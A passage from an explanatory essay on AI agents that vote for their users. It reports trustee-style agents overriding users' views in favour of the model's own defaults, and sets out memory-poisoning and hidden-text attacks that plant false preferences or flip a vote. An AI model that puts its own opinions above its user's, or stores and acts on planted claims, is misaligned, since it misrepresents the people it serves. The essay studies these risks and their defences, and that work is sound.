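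Experts largely agree on five of the subjects, including vaccines, genetically modified food and carbon emissions. The trustees usually moved towards the experts' position when the future counted heavily. On average across the models, 75 percent of the delegates' votes supported restricting carbon emissions, compared with nearly all of the trustees'.

On ten contested issues where experts have no agreed answer, such as immigration and the minimum wage, the trustees moved towards the model's default.

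| Model | Delegate votes matching the default | Trustee votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Republicans and lower-income people saw the largest changes. On contested issues, Republicans' votes matched the default 19 percent of the time with a delegate and 62 percent with a trustee, while Democrats' matches fell from 92 to 86 percent. The rate rose from 54 to 76 percent for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73 to 78 percent for those earning over $100,000. If a co-operative's agents acted as trustees like these, they would most often override the members whose views differed most from the model's.

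The experiment can't show how much of the movement towards expert opinion came from weighing evidence about the voter's interests. On every subject where experts agree, each model's default already matched the experts' position. A trustee that simply followed its default would therefore have looked well informed on vaccines and biased on immigration.

The voters' biographies also came from GPT-4o, so no real person could say whether a trustee had served them well or a delegate had predicted them correctly. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may be better at separating facts from their own opinions. The researchers also didn't give any voter a particular false belief and then correct it. A test closer to Ana's case would be to tell the agent how much she values each outcome, change only the chance of fraud, and see whether any other part of its judgement changed.

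### Telling Ana and letting her decide

The agent can tell Ana what it has found instead of silently following or overruling the false report. It could say, "You seem to oppose the plan because of a report that the contractor took deposits and disappeared. I can find no such case in the court records, and two of the three buildings say the work was finished. Do you still want to vote no?" If she accepts the correction and changes her vote, a delegate and a trustee will vote the same way. If she doesn't, the agent has learned that it had her reasons wrong or that she doesn't trust its evidence.

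The correction can change her vote without convincing her completely. If it lowers her estimate of fraud from 60 to 25 percent, the expected value of a yes vote is +2.5 and she will vote yes. If her estimate falls only to 40 percent, the value is −2 and she will still vote no.

Telling her also lets her catch the agent's own errors. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that a chatbot's fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, partly because people believed true headlines less after the chatbot wrongly labelled them false. The study used an older model, but checking a claim about a small local firm is hard for any model, because there may be little to find. The agent should show Ana its sources and say what it couldn't confirm, so she can ring one of the three buildings herself.

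Even a less informative message might help. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, which pooled many experiments, getting people to think about accuracy reduced their intention to share false news by 10 percent. Before offering any correction, the agent could ask Ana how likely she thinks the report is to be true. She might realise she never really believed it, and her answer would at least show the agent whether she believes the report or just shared it carelessly. Pennycook and colleagues measured sharing rather than voting, though, so the effect on her vote is uncertain.

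Each message of this kind takes some of Ana's attention, and outsiders can plant stories faster than an agent can ask about them. If she doesn't reply by Friday, the agent could abstain, which removes a no vote she would have cast, or vote no as she last indicated. Unless she has told it otherwise, voting no is easier to justify because she can recognise that vote as hers.

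## How outsiders plant content in an agent's picture of its user

The invented report about the contractor entered Ana's records because she opened it, saved it and sent it on. An outsider can also target the agent directly. If the agent reads a page with a false claim about Ana and adds the claim to her profile, she may never see it. *Memory poisoning* means getting an agent to store false or slanted content in its memory, where it affects later answers.

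### How outside text reaches the profile

An agent that read only what Ana typed would be hard to poison, but it wouldn't be much use. Most of the work people give to agents involves text that somebody else wrote, which can arrive in several ways:

- Web pages and feeds. Ana asks for a summary of an article about boilers, or a daily digest of the co-operative's forum.
- Shared documents. Anyone with access to a neighbour's spreadsheet of installers' quotes can add a comment to it.
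- Tool outputs. A tool is a program the agent calls, such as a mail search, and the agent reads whatever it returns. The results may include an email from a stranger.
- Passages the user pastes in. Ana copies a salesman's letter into the chat to ask what it means.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) studies a case in which a user gives her agent an outside source and asks a harmless question about it. Even though she has done nothing careless, the agent may store a rule from the source as if it were her own requirement, then follow it when she later asks for help with an email, a calendar entry, a shared document or a form.

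*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) distinguishes planted claims about the world from planted claims about the user. If an outsider plants "heat pumps stop working in frost," the agent still tries to follow Ana's values but is misinformed about heat pumps. If the outsider plants "the user opposes heat pumps," the agent can act on that supposed opinion without considering her values at all. The agent can check the claim about frost against other sources, but only Ana can confirm whether she opposes heat pumps.

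### Why the effect outlasts the session

If an agent has no memory, a misleading page stops influencing it when the conversation ends. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference might leak every later invoice, even after the email has left its context.

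By then, the agent may have only the memory entry, which may not record that the sentence came from a stranger. The agent might have been suspicious of that sentence on a web page, but it reads the same sentence in the profile as trusted background about its user.

A single planted entry can outweigh a lot of real evidence. Based on Ana's four messages, the odds that she supports the heat pumps are 9 to 1. Suppose opponents of the plan are 20 times as likely as supporters to tell their agent outright that they oppose it. If the agent mistakes a planted entry for such a statement, the odds fall to 9 to 20, a probability of 31 percent.

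The agent may also add to the problem by writing new entries under the influence of a planted one. Yang and colleagues distinguish this from the planted entry itself staying in memory. If Ana's agent votes no because of the planted entry, then counts its own vote as a second statement from her, the odds fall to 9 to 400, a probability of about 2 percent. Deleting the planted entry would not remove the new one.

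Yang and colleagues added harmful text to a single tool output, then followed the agent through later tasks in series of up to 60 sessions. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, though the effects varied widely.

### From watch histories to agent memories

Personalised websites had a similar weakness before language models. In 2013, *Take This Personally*, by Xing, Meng and colleagues, showed that an outside web page could add false activity to a visitor's history on YouTube, Google or Amazon and so change what they saw there. The paper called this a pollution attack. The attacker had to get the victim to visit the page, usually while signed in to the service, and had to know roughly how the service used people's histories.

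On new YouTube accounts, the attack worked for all 100 channels researchers tried to promote. The promoted videos took both personalised places in the suggestions beside each of 114 test videos. A new account has no real history to offset the false one, and an agent that has just started working for someone would be in much the same position.

Early attacks on agents required more access. The attack in *AgentPoison* (2024) required write access to an agent's memory or knowledge base. MINJA, a 2025 attack by Dong and colleagues, required only the ability to send the agent requests. But Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027), in *MEMORY Wins All*, point out that MINJA assumes several people share the agent. An outsider normally has neither kind of access to an agent that runs on Ana's computer and takes requests only from her. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls attacks that need direct access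 impractical and instead examines content that agents save from their tools during ordinary work.

### How often a planted preference takes effect

A planted claim affects a later decision only if the agent saves it, retrieves it at the right time and acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each step for six models. In their tests, the attacker controlled a document or web page that the user gave to the assistant, but could not access the assistant's memory or later conversations.

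When the assistants managed their own memories, they saved between 64 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 99.8 percent (GPT-5.5) of the false claims about the user, such as claims about preferences and beliefs. When a separate program decided what to save, it saved 14 to 86 percent. The researchers had refined the planted text through repeated testing. With a cruder version, the two GPT models saved less than 5 percent of the claims when managing their own memories, but DeepSeek saved 79 percent.

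The later steps depended on whether the new conversation had anything to do with the planted claim.

| Step | Related conversation | Unrelated conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The system retrieves the saved claim | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| The assistant acts on it once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| All steps succeed, including saving | 41–74% | 0–1% |

This pattern makes the attack hard to notice. A false claim about Ana's view of heat pumps would probably have no effect for months while her agent helps with recipes and train times, then come up when the agent has to vote.

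Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and each product stored the false claim in 24 of 25 cases. They chose attacks that had succeeded in their other tests, so the result shows that real products were vulnerable but not how often a typical attack would work.

True statements can also distort an agent's picture of its user. In *Is it my preference?*, Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated a social platform where agents share experiences. An attacker's agent posted that its own user preferred a particular tool, which was true in the simulation. Other agents read the post, and their memory systems often recorded the preference as belonging to their own users. In the three systems the researchers examined closely, 76 to 99 percent of the stored entries attributed the preference to the wrong user and didn't mention the other agent.

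Across five memory systems and six models, the agents then chose the attacker's tool for an average of 92 percent of requests. The result depended mostly on whose preference the memory recorded. Agents followed an entry more than 90 percent of the time when it wrongly attributed the preference to their own user, but less than 10 percent of the time when the attribution was correct.

Every post was labeled with the agent that wrote it, so the information needed to avoid the mistake was available. When the researchers had the memory systems mark each entry as belonging to "my owner" or "other", the systems assigned at least 92 percent to their own user. This shows that they had attributed the preferences to the wrong person rather than just left out the name.

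A choice between similar tools is easy to influence, because the user has no other reason to prefer one. Ana's profile contains other evidence about heat pumps, which might limit the damage. But if a neighbour's agent writes on the co-operative's forum that its user will vote no because of the noise, the agents of the other 79 members could make the same mistake.

### Slanted comments in a daily summary

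Seo and colleagues tested whether opinions in public comments can enter an agent's memory and change its later answers. They used OpenClaw, a program for running a personal agent on one's own computer, with seven language models. Every day, the agent summarised trending posts on a private copy of a social network, where the researchers had placed slanted comments. It then recommended products and answered questions about celebrity rumours, political issues and election candidates.

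In these two tasks, each of the six smaller models gave answers with the planted slant at least 96 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5.5 did so 91 percent of the time. Without the attack, the smaller models gave such answers 17.9 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 41.8 percent of the time, so the attack added about 80 percentage points for the smaller models and 49 for GPT-5.5.

These rates apply only if the user has installed an add-on supplied by the attacker. The add-on summarised the feed, but it also controlled which comments the agent saved and how it recorded them. When the researchers removed those functions, DeepSeek V4-Flash gave slanted answers only 3 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the subject. In three of the four subjects, this was lower than with no attack, so there is no sign that the planted comments alone had the intended effect. Genuine comments far outnumbered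 them in the feed.

But people do install add-ons from strangers. This one passed the automated audit at OpenClaw's official add-on store, so a user would have had no warning.

The researchers also found signs that opinions can enter an agent's memory with no attacker involved. They had an agent summarise real Reddit discussions and then asked it about the same subjects. The agent took the side they were tracking in 45 percent of its answers with an empty memory, 55 percent after summarising all the comments and 73 percent after summarising only that side's comments. But they used just 30 discussions per subject, and the results were uneven. On politics, the summary of all the comments had a larger effect than the one-sided summary.

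In most of these tests, the agent was asked for its own opinion, whereas a voting agent has to predict its user's. In one test closer to Ana's situation, the agent drafted emails for users who had explicitly taken the opposite side from the planted comments, and GPT-5.5 weakened the user's position in at least 87 percent of the drafts. So even a direct statement from Ana might not fully protect her from a planted opinion.

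Planted claims had less effect when they contradicted what the model had learned in training. When Seo and colleagues planted support for conspiracy theories about famous historical events, the agent endorsed the theories 28 percent of the time. This rose to 63 percent when they replaced the well-known names with invented ones. A planted claim about a little-known firm such as Ana's contractor is more like the claims with invented names.

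As a defence, the researchers had a language model check each memory entry for slanted content when the agent saved it. The filter caught 82.1 percent of the planted entries, though only 63 percent of those about politics, and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of harmless ones. If 10 of the 1,000 entries in a profile were planted, it would catch about 8 of them and also flag about 55 genuine entries. The filter could do worse on a voting agent's profile. The harmless entries in the test came from neutral comments, but Ana's real opinions aren't neutral, so a filter that looks for slant might remove them too.

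### Companies that want assistants to remember them

Microsoft (2026) found attempts outside the laboratory as well. Companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and clicking one opened the visitor's own AI assistant with a request the company had written. The request asked the assistant for a summary, but also to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the businesses sold security products. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely available.

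These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the message. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

The companies wanted customers, but an entry about a trusted source could also change a vote. Suppose Ana's agent has stored a boiler manufacturer as an authority on heating. It might then use the manufacturer's figure of €200 for the yearly savings from a heat pump instead of the engineers' €600. The agent could then vote no when Ana would have voted yes, even if its account of what she cares about is correct.

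### Attacks on the proposal

An attacker can also tamper with the text of the proposal and leave the profile unchanged. Andy Hall, whose Stanford students trained voting agents, tried this on his own agent in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. He worked with Claude to write an overview of his views on how companies should be run, then gave the agent a real shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended voting no, for reasons he recognised as his own.

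Hall next added text to the proposal that the model could read but a person would not see. The text falsely claimed that several large investors and both of the main firms that advise shareholders supported the proposal. The agent now recommended voting yes.

This is one demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed. Hall says advanced models often detect hidden text and object to it. He attributes the reversal to the false claims of support, but the hidden text also contained an instruction to vote yes, so we can't tell which changed the agent's answer.

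He also tested visible text. He built another agent to follow the principles of ISS, one of the two advisory firms, and it opposed a proposal that Disney report on its diversity efforts. It switched to supporting the proposal when he added a section claiming that major investors had backed such ideas. Still, this agent was much harder to sway by changing the wording than one without the ISS principles, so detailed instructions may give a voting agent some protection.

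Hall's stated views were the same before and after the attack, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, Ana would not find a false entry in her profile by reading the heat pump proposal, however carefully. A planted preference can affect every later vote on the subject, while a doctored proposal normally affects only one. But if the agent stores its vote as evidence of what its user wants, the doctored proposal also changes the profile.

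### One voter or many

An attacker who targets one person must plant content where that person's agent will read it, and usually gains a single vote. That may be enough to change a close result among the co-operative's 80 members. A DAO is more exposed, because deceiving one large token holder's agent could gain more votes than deceiving thousands of small holders' agents.

In a large election, an attacker would do better to use public content that many agents read. In the earlier example with 10,000 voters, a bias shared by the agents reversed the result by flipping 5 percent of the yes votes. A single post could do the same if 10 percent of the yes voters' agents read it and half of those agents switched to no.

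An attack that depends on an add-on reaches fewer people. Even if the add-on reversed the votes of 91 percent of the yes voters who installed it, about 4 percent of all yes voters would have to install it to erase their 52 percent majority.

The proposal is the one text that every agent has to read. Hall expects campaigns to test their wording on the leading models, much as website owners already write for search engines. He imagines a future in which three systems cast 80 percent of shareholder votes, so that a company or an activist could study those three instead of persuading millions of people.

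Other people can at least notice and correct a false claim in a public text. If the boiler salesman sends a long document only to Ana, and she has her agent summarise it, nobody else might ever read it.

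## Telling a change of mind from a planted claim, and when to ask

Suppose Ana's profile says that she supports heat pumps, and her agent then reads the sentence "I'd rather keep the gas boilers." The agent can't tell from the wording alone why the sentence is there. Ana may have changed her mind about the cost, mean only the boiler in a holiday flat, or be joking after the fourth meeting on the subject this month. The sentence may also come from a boiler salesman's letter that she pasted into the chat.

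The agent can't safely accept every statement that contradicts its record of Ana's views, because anyone who can get text into its memory could then change that record. But if it rejects them all, it will miss her real changes of mind and keep voting for opinions she has given up.

### A limit on rules that use only timing and source

Two clues are cheap to check: how long ago something last confirmed the old entry, and which channel the new claim came through. In the paper that introduced their memory system CAPTURE in September 2026, Hossain and colleagues proved a limit on every rule that uses only these two clues:

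share of planted claims accepted + share of real changes rejected ≥ 1 − d

d measures how well timing and channel can separate real changes from planted claims, from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect separation). When d is 0.3, the share of planted claims accepted and the share of real changes rejected must add up to at least 70 percent, so a rule that accepts only 10 percent of planted claims must reject at least 60 percent of real changes.

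A rule of this kind is a list of the combinations of timing and channel that it accepts. For the proof, suppose the rule accepts a share g of real changes and a share a of planted claims. Its error rates are then a for planted claims and 1 − g for real changes, which add up to 1 − (g − a). By definition, d is the largest value of g − a that any such rule can achieve, so the total can't fall below 1 − d.

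For example, suppose timing doesn't help, and 40 percent of real changes reach the agent in Ana's own messages and the rest in shared notes and other documents. Only 10 percent of planted claims arrive in her messages, because she seldom pastes in other people's text. A rule of accepting only what appears in her messages lets through 10 percent of planted claims and rejects 60 percent of real changes, which is exactly the limit. If attackers learn to write text that she pastes in more often, so that 40 percent of planted claims arrive in her messages, d falls to zero and the rule does no better than a coin toss.

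The limit assumes an attacker who can see the conversation, knows how the defence works, and chooses the wording and timing of each claim. The attacker can't log in as Ana, read the agent's private memory, or tamper with her answer when the agent asks her something. A real change counts only if she expresses it, so the theorem doesn't cover jokes and typos. The limit is a minimum, and a defender who doesn't know the attacker's methods may do worse.

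The sum gives both error rates equal weight, which may not suit a particular user. If 98 of 100 contradictions are real changes of mind and 2 are planted claims, the rule in the example rejects about 59 real changes to block about 2 planted claims. Ana might reasonably prefer a more trusting agent.

The theorem doesn't apply to rules that use more information. Two claims can arrive through the same channel after the same delay, but one may follow a month of questions about noise while the other follows nothing related. Hossain and colleagues prove that using the full history never worsens the best achievable result against a given attacker, and usually improves it if the history contains such clues.

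They also measured the difference on 480 matched pairs of real and planted claims. A filter that trusted only the user's channel accepted 20.8 percent of the planted claims and rejected 45.6 percent of the real changes, so its error rates added up to 66.5 percent. They estimated d at 0.335, which puts the filter at the estimated limit for that attacker. A separate program that read the whole history was right 83.5 percent of the time on held-out pairs, so its two error rates added up to 33 percent.

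### How CAPTURE handles a contradiction

CAPTURE starts with a small language model that turns each new piece of text into a structured claim. The claim records what the text says, whether it is for or against something, how widely it applies, how long it is likely to last, how confident the model is and where the text came from. About seven in ten items in the study contained no preference at all, so the model has to learn when to extract nothing.

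A second program, which the researchers call the gate, then chooses one of six actions:

- keep the old entry unchanged
- add a new entry
- narrow the old entry, for example to "supports heat pumps, except in the holiday flat"
- replace the old entry
- quarantine the claim until other evidence supports it
- ask the user

The option to narrow an entry is useful because many claims that seem to contradict an entry are true in only one setting. When simulated users wanted different things in different settings, CAPTURE correctly narrowed the entry 71 percent of the time. A simpler system that replaced old claims with new ones did so 4 percent of the time.

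Entries also fade at different speeds, depending on which of three layers they belong to. Before a learned adjustment is applied, an entry about a lasting value keeps 93 percent of its weight after a week, one tied to a particular setting keeps 50 percent, and one about a passing goal keeps 3 percent. So Ana's concern for her neighbours would outlast her irritation after a long meeting. People seem to want this kind of fading. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, one person said of a passing mood that "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough."

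CAPTURE replaces a lasting entry only after the user makes two high-confidence statements in separate sessions or three in one session, so a single pasted sentence can't overturn what the agent has recorded about Ana's values.

A quarantined claim stays in storage, but the agent can't use it in its answers. If nothing confirms the claim within about 14 days, the system removes it. 58 percent of the blocked attacks ended this way. But a vote may come before the claim is confirmed. If Ana really changes her mind on Wednesday and the claim goes into quarantine, her agent will still vote the old way on Friday unless it asks her.

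CAPTURE checks which entries affected an answer by removing each entry the answer cited and generating the answer again. If removing "opposes heat pumps" changes Ana's predicted vote from no to yes, the vote depends on that entry, so the entry's origin is worth checking. The check can miss a claim that several entries repeat.

### Results on simulated and real histories

The researchers tested CAPTURE on 480 simulated chat histories from 96 invented users. Some users changed their minds suddenly, some gradually, and some switched back and forth. The attacks came through outside documents, poisoned summaries, or text the user pasted into the chat.

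| How the system treats new claims | Planted claims that changed an answer | Real changes followed | Planted claims that worked once attackers adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the most recent | 51.6% | 85.7% | not tested |
| Replaces whatever they contradict | 34.8% | 81.5% | 37.2% |
| Accepts only the user's channel | 20.0% | 74.1% | 22.1% |
| Learns from the same labels as CAPTURE, without layers | 15.9% | 82.1% | 27.9% |
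| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 24.7% |

CAPTURE blocked more attacks than the source filter and followed more real changes of mind. Its advantage came from pasted text, where attacks succeeded 43.6 percent of the time against the filter and 17.5 percent against CAPTURE. The filter did slightly better against instructions hidden in outside documents, which succeeded 4.8 percent of the time, compared with 7.0 percent for CAPTURE. Source information still helps CAPTURE, since attacks succeeded 14 percentage points more often without it.

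Most of CAPTURE's improvement over simpler systems seems to come from training on labelled examples. A more ordinary program trained on the same labels came within 4.4 points of CAPTURE on attacks and 1.4 points on real changes.

CAPTURE's advantage over the source filter disappeared once attackers adapted. These attackers had a copy of CAPTURE's trained weights and tried 32 paraphrases of each claim to find the one most likely to get through. They succeeded 24.7 percent of the time against CAPTURE and 22.1 percent against the filter, a difference that isn't statistically reliable. CAPTURE still followed more of the real changes of mind in the main test than the filter did. Of the original attacks that got past CAPTURE, 21 percent repeatedly asserted a small shift, which looks much like a person gradually changing their mind.

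Twelve outsiders who hadn't seen the researchers' attack templates also wrote 240 attacks. Of these, 18.3 percent succeeded against CAPTURE and 26.3 percent against the source filter. This is better evidence that the defence works against people who haven't studied it, although the targets were still simulated users.

To get more natural histories, the researchers had 40 people use a neutral assistant for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. They then replayed the chats to each system and added six planted claims per person. The planted claims succeeded 12 percent of the time against CAPTURE and 15 percent against the filter, with overlapping margins of error. The researchers wrote the planted claims themselves, and whenever a system asked a question, it received the participant's own label, so the answer was always correct.

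Hossain and colleagues ran all these tests on their own system, and most of the evidence comes from simulated chats. Their examples of preferences, such as a programmer's favourite language, are easier to state than a view on spending reserves.

### Other defences that rely on the source

*The Price of Safety* (2026) explains that defences can operate when the agent stores a claim, when it retrieves one or just before it acts. Screening claims before they are stored works poorly against plain falsehoods, because a sentence saying that Ana opposes heat pumps looks the same whether it is true or false. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added ordinary false statements, such as a wrong number of playlists, to an agent's memory. These statements contained no instructions to the agent and made up 1.2 percent of the memory, but they cut the agent's accuracy from 85 to 30 percent. A screening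 program that caught 83 percent of hidden instructions in another test refused none of the 360 false memories.

Karunanidhi, whose company makes the memory system in the test, then tried ranking memories partly by how trustworthy their source was. This had no measurable effect at the system's standard setting. A trusted source added at most 0.175 points to a memory's ranking score, while the false memories gained 0.32 points because their wording closely matched the expected questions.

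Weighting the source much more heavily restored accuracy to 70 percent in a test where most outside content was harmless. But when the correct answers came from outside sources, the system retrieved none of them and accuracy fell to 4 percent. Ana's agent could fail to retrieve the engineers' report for the same reason. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of retrieved entries from untrusted sources instead of lowering all their scores, but hasn't built this.

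An agent can also cap its trust in an entry at its trust in the source. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), an entry gets the lower of two scores, one for its source and one for its content, so a confidently worded entry from a doubtful source still scores low. If the agent summarises an untrusted web page, the summary gets the same low cap as the page. *Forget to Improve* (2026) reports that planted entries succeeded about 80 percent of the time without a source check and not at all with one, though the check became weaker when attackers forged the origin.

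*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) instead reduces trust in entries as they age. This removes stale opinions, but it could also lead the agent to trust a newly planted claim more than something Ana said two years ago and still believes.

All of these methods need accurate source labels, but agents often lose track of who said what. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two agent systems stored after conversations in which an assistant made proposals that the user never acknowledged. Of the proposals the systems kept, they recorded 86 to 100 percent as confirmed information. If Ana's agent suggests that she might dislike the noise and she changes the subject, the agent could record in her profile that she dislikes it. The program that receives each message should therefore attach the source label, so the language model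 doesn't have to reconstruct it later.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking Ana gives the agent information that no rule for sorting old records can provide. But each question costs her some attention, so the agent needs a way to decide when to ask. Let p be the chance that it would vote wrongly, s the stake (how bad a wrong vote would be), and c the cost of interrupting her. If it votes without asking, its expected loss is p × s. If it asks and she answers correctly, the loss is c. It should therefore ask when:

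p × s > c

Suppose a wrong vote would do 10 units of harm and asking the user would do 1. If the agent has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, the expected harm of voting is 3, so it should ask. At 5 percent the expected harm is only 0.5, so it should vote. The two options are equal at 10 percent. This rule makes precise Buterin's proposal to ask about important, uncertain votes. Under it, an agent that is nearly sure should still ask if a wrong vote would do enough harm.

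Asking is less useful if Ana sometimes misreads the question. If the chance that her answer is wrong is e, the agent should ask when (p − e) × s > c. In the simulated chats used to test CAPTURE, users' answers were right 92 percent of the time. An 8 percent chance of a wrong answer would raise the dividing line from 10 to 18 percent.

Some questions reduce the chance of error without settling the vote. In the earlier example, asking whether Ana expects to save €600 a year cut that chance from 50 to 20 percent. At a stake of 10, the answer is worth 3, more than the 1 deducted for asking. Asking whether she cares about the climate cut the chance only from 50 to 45 percent, so that answer is worth 0.5 and the agent shouldn't ask.

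*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had language models do this calculation. For each possible question, the model estimated the likely answers, how much they would improve its final choice, and whether that improvement outweighed the burden of asking. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. In one test, the models had to guess animals, worth 1 point each, and diagnose illnesses, worth 10. The new method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best rule based on a fixed level of confidence, which treats a wrong animal and a wrong diagnosis alike.

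For a vote, it is safer to set the stake as though Ana's vote decided the matter. Even if each of the other 79 members were equally likely to vote yes or no, her vote would decide the result only about 9 percent of the time, so an agent that counts only her influence on the outcome would multiply the stake by 0.09 and seldom ask. But if other members' agents share its mistake, they may together reverse the result, even though each judged its own vote too unimportant to ask about. Ana may also mind being on record as voting for something she opposes.

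How much a question burdens Ana depends on what else she has to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention, so a question about one leaves less time for the others. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier experiments that measured how long people take to recover from a badly timed interruption. An agent could save minor questions for a weekly list and interrupt Ana only when a deadline is close.

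The agent can also act first if mistakes are easy to reverse. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of asking with the value of acting and accepting a correction afterwards. If the co-operative lets members change their votes until Friday, the agent could vote on Monday and tell Ana what it did. This works only if she reads the message. On the Habermolt website, few users revised what their agents had submitted.

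### Confident errors

The weak point of the rule is p, the chance of error, because the agent has to estimate it for itself. Suppose Ana has just installed the agent and it has no real evidence about her view of heat pumps, so the odds are even. It then reads a planted entry and mistakes it for a direct statement, which opponents of the plan are 20 times as likely to make as supporters. The agent now puts its chance of error in voting no at 5 percent and its expected loss at 0.5, so it votes no without asking. Its chance of error is actually still 50 percent, and its expected loss is 5.

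When the profile also contains Ana's four real messages, the same planted entry leaves the agent unsure enough to ask. But the agent stops asking if it later counts its own no vote as another statement from her. The unsigned document that raised its confidence to 99.6 percent also stops it from asking, because at that level it would ask only if the stake were more than 244 times the cost of asking.

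Experiments suggest that language models stay confident when their sources are bad. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90 percent of the time when its confidence is 90 percent. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models that answered questions using retrieved passages, and found an average gap of more than 40 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. In closer tests of two of these models, adding passages that supported a wrong answer made calibration much worse but left confidence about the same. Adding irrelevant passages made the models more confident.

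Larger models aren't necessarily better at this. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging writers' ages from their text, and for five of the six, confidence was no useful guide to whether the model was right. Inferring Ana's opinion from her writing is a similar task. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that confidence was largely independent of accuracy, and that models trusted an answer more when it was their own than when it came from the user.

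The error can also depend on difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. An agent with this pattern would ask Ana unnecessarily about votes that are easy to predict and fail to ask about the hard ones.

In a survey experiment reported in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), digital twins answered a question themselves if they were more than 75 percent confident and otherwise left it to the person. They answered 51.1 percent of the questions, but their answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale.

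Training can make a model's reported confidence more accurate. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a small model to do this, and on one set of questions, the share of its wrong answers that it gave with more than 50 percent confidence fell from 84.8 to 13.3 percent. CAPTURE's gate was also well calibrated when choosing an action. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average, across 720 events that people had labelled independently.

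However, calibration is an average over the test cases, and an attacker can look for the cases where the model is confident and wrong. The adaptive attackers did this when they picked the paraphrases least likely to make CAPTURE quarantine a claim or ask about it. Good calibration on ordinary messages therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will ask about a planted one.

Having the model check its own profile helps a little. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented user and set them tasks such as describing the user's flat. Between 35 and 49 percent of the models' claims about the user had no adequate support. The models could hardly do these tasks without inventing details, so the rate might be lower in a profile written for voting.

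When reviewing their own claims, most models identified fairly well which of their answers contained more unsupported claims. But the models that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to have made the most, although this pattern is uncertain with only 12 models. A company could use self-review to decide which entries to check first, but shouldn't choose a model for reporting few errors.

### A profile that Ana can read and correct

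If Ana can read her profile, she can find errors that the agent treats as certain. *PersonaMem-v3* compares a plain-text profile with a searchable database of separate facts. Users can read the plain-text profile and edit outdated or wrong entries.

People want to correct these systems. In the interviews about AI companions, one person objected when the AI inferred that he preferred a listener to someone who gave advice. Another said the AI treated her as introverted everywhere, but that explicit corrections could help. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) also asked for a way to fix errors, although some didn't know that tools for managing an assistant's memory existed.

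Users who want to correct their profiles may still miss the errors in them. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), a study of 184 people, found that people misremember which ideas and texts they produced with AI and which they produced alone. Ana may therefore accept an entry as her own opinion when it came from a draft her agent wrote. In the study of small talk with a chatbot, one man gave up his own survey answer after reading the model's explanation. Researchers could test user review directly by adding false entries to users' profiles and counting how many the users find.

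Profile length is another obstacle. Sun and colleagues ran a pilot with only two simulated users and told the models to keep earlier entries. Some profiles grew from three facts to more than 120 inferred traits in eight rounds. The researchers saw no model withdraw an inference because the user had contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 kept the trait "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

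Ana won't read 120 lines before every vote, but she might read two. The agent could remove entries one at a time, or in groups that make the same claim, and show her only those whose removal changes the vote. It might write, "I plan to vote no, mainly because of the entry 'opposes heat pumps', saved on 3 March from a web page." Ana could then see that she had never said so. This check doesn't use the agent's confidence, but the recorded source must be accurate and Ana must read the message before the deadline.

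Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each entry as something the user said, something the model inferred from stated evidence, or something the model generated without evidence. With these labels, Ana would know where to look first, and the agent could refuse to cast an important vote based on unsupported entries alone.

### Random checks

The agent can also ask Ana about votes picked at random, however sure it is of her answer. It should record its prediction first and avoid revealing it in the question. If it would be wrong on 20 percent of votes, ten random checks will expose at least one error with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. Smaller error rates take more checks to find:

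| Agent's error rate | Chance of finding an error in 10 checks | In 20 checks | In 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

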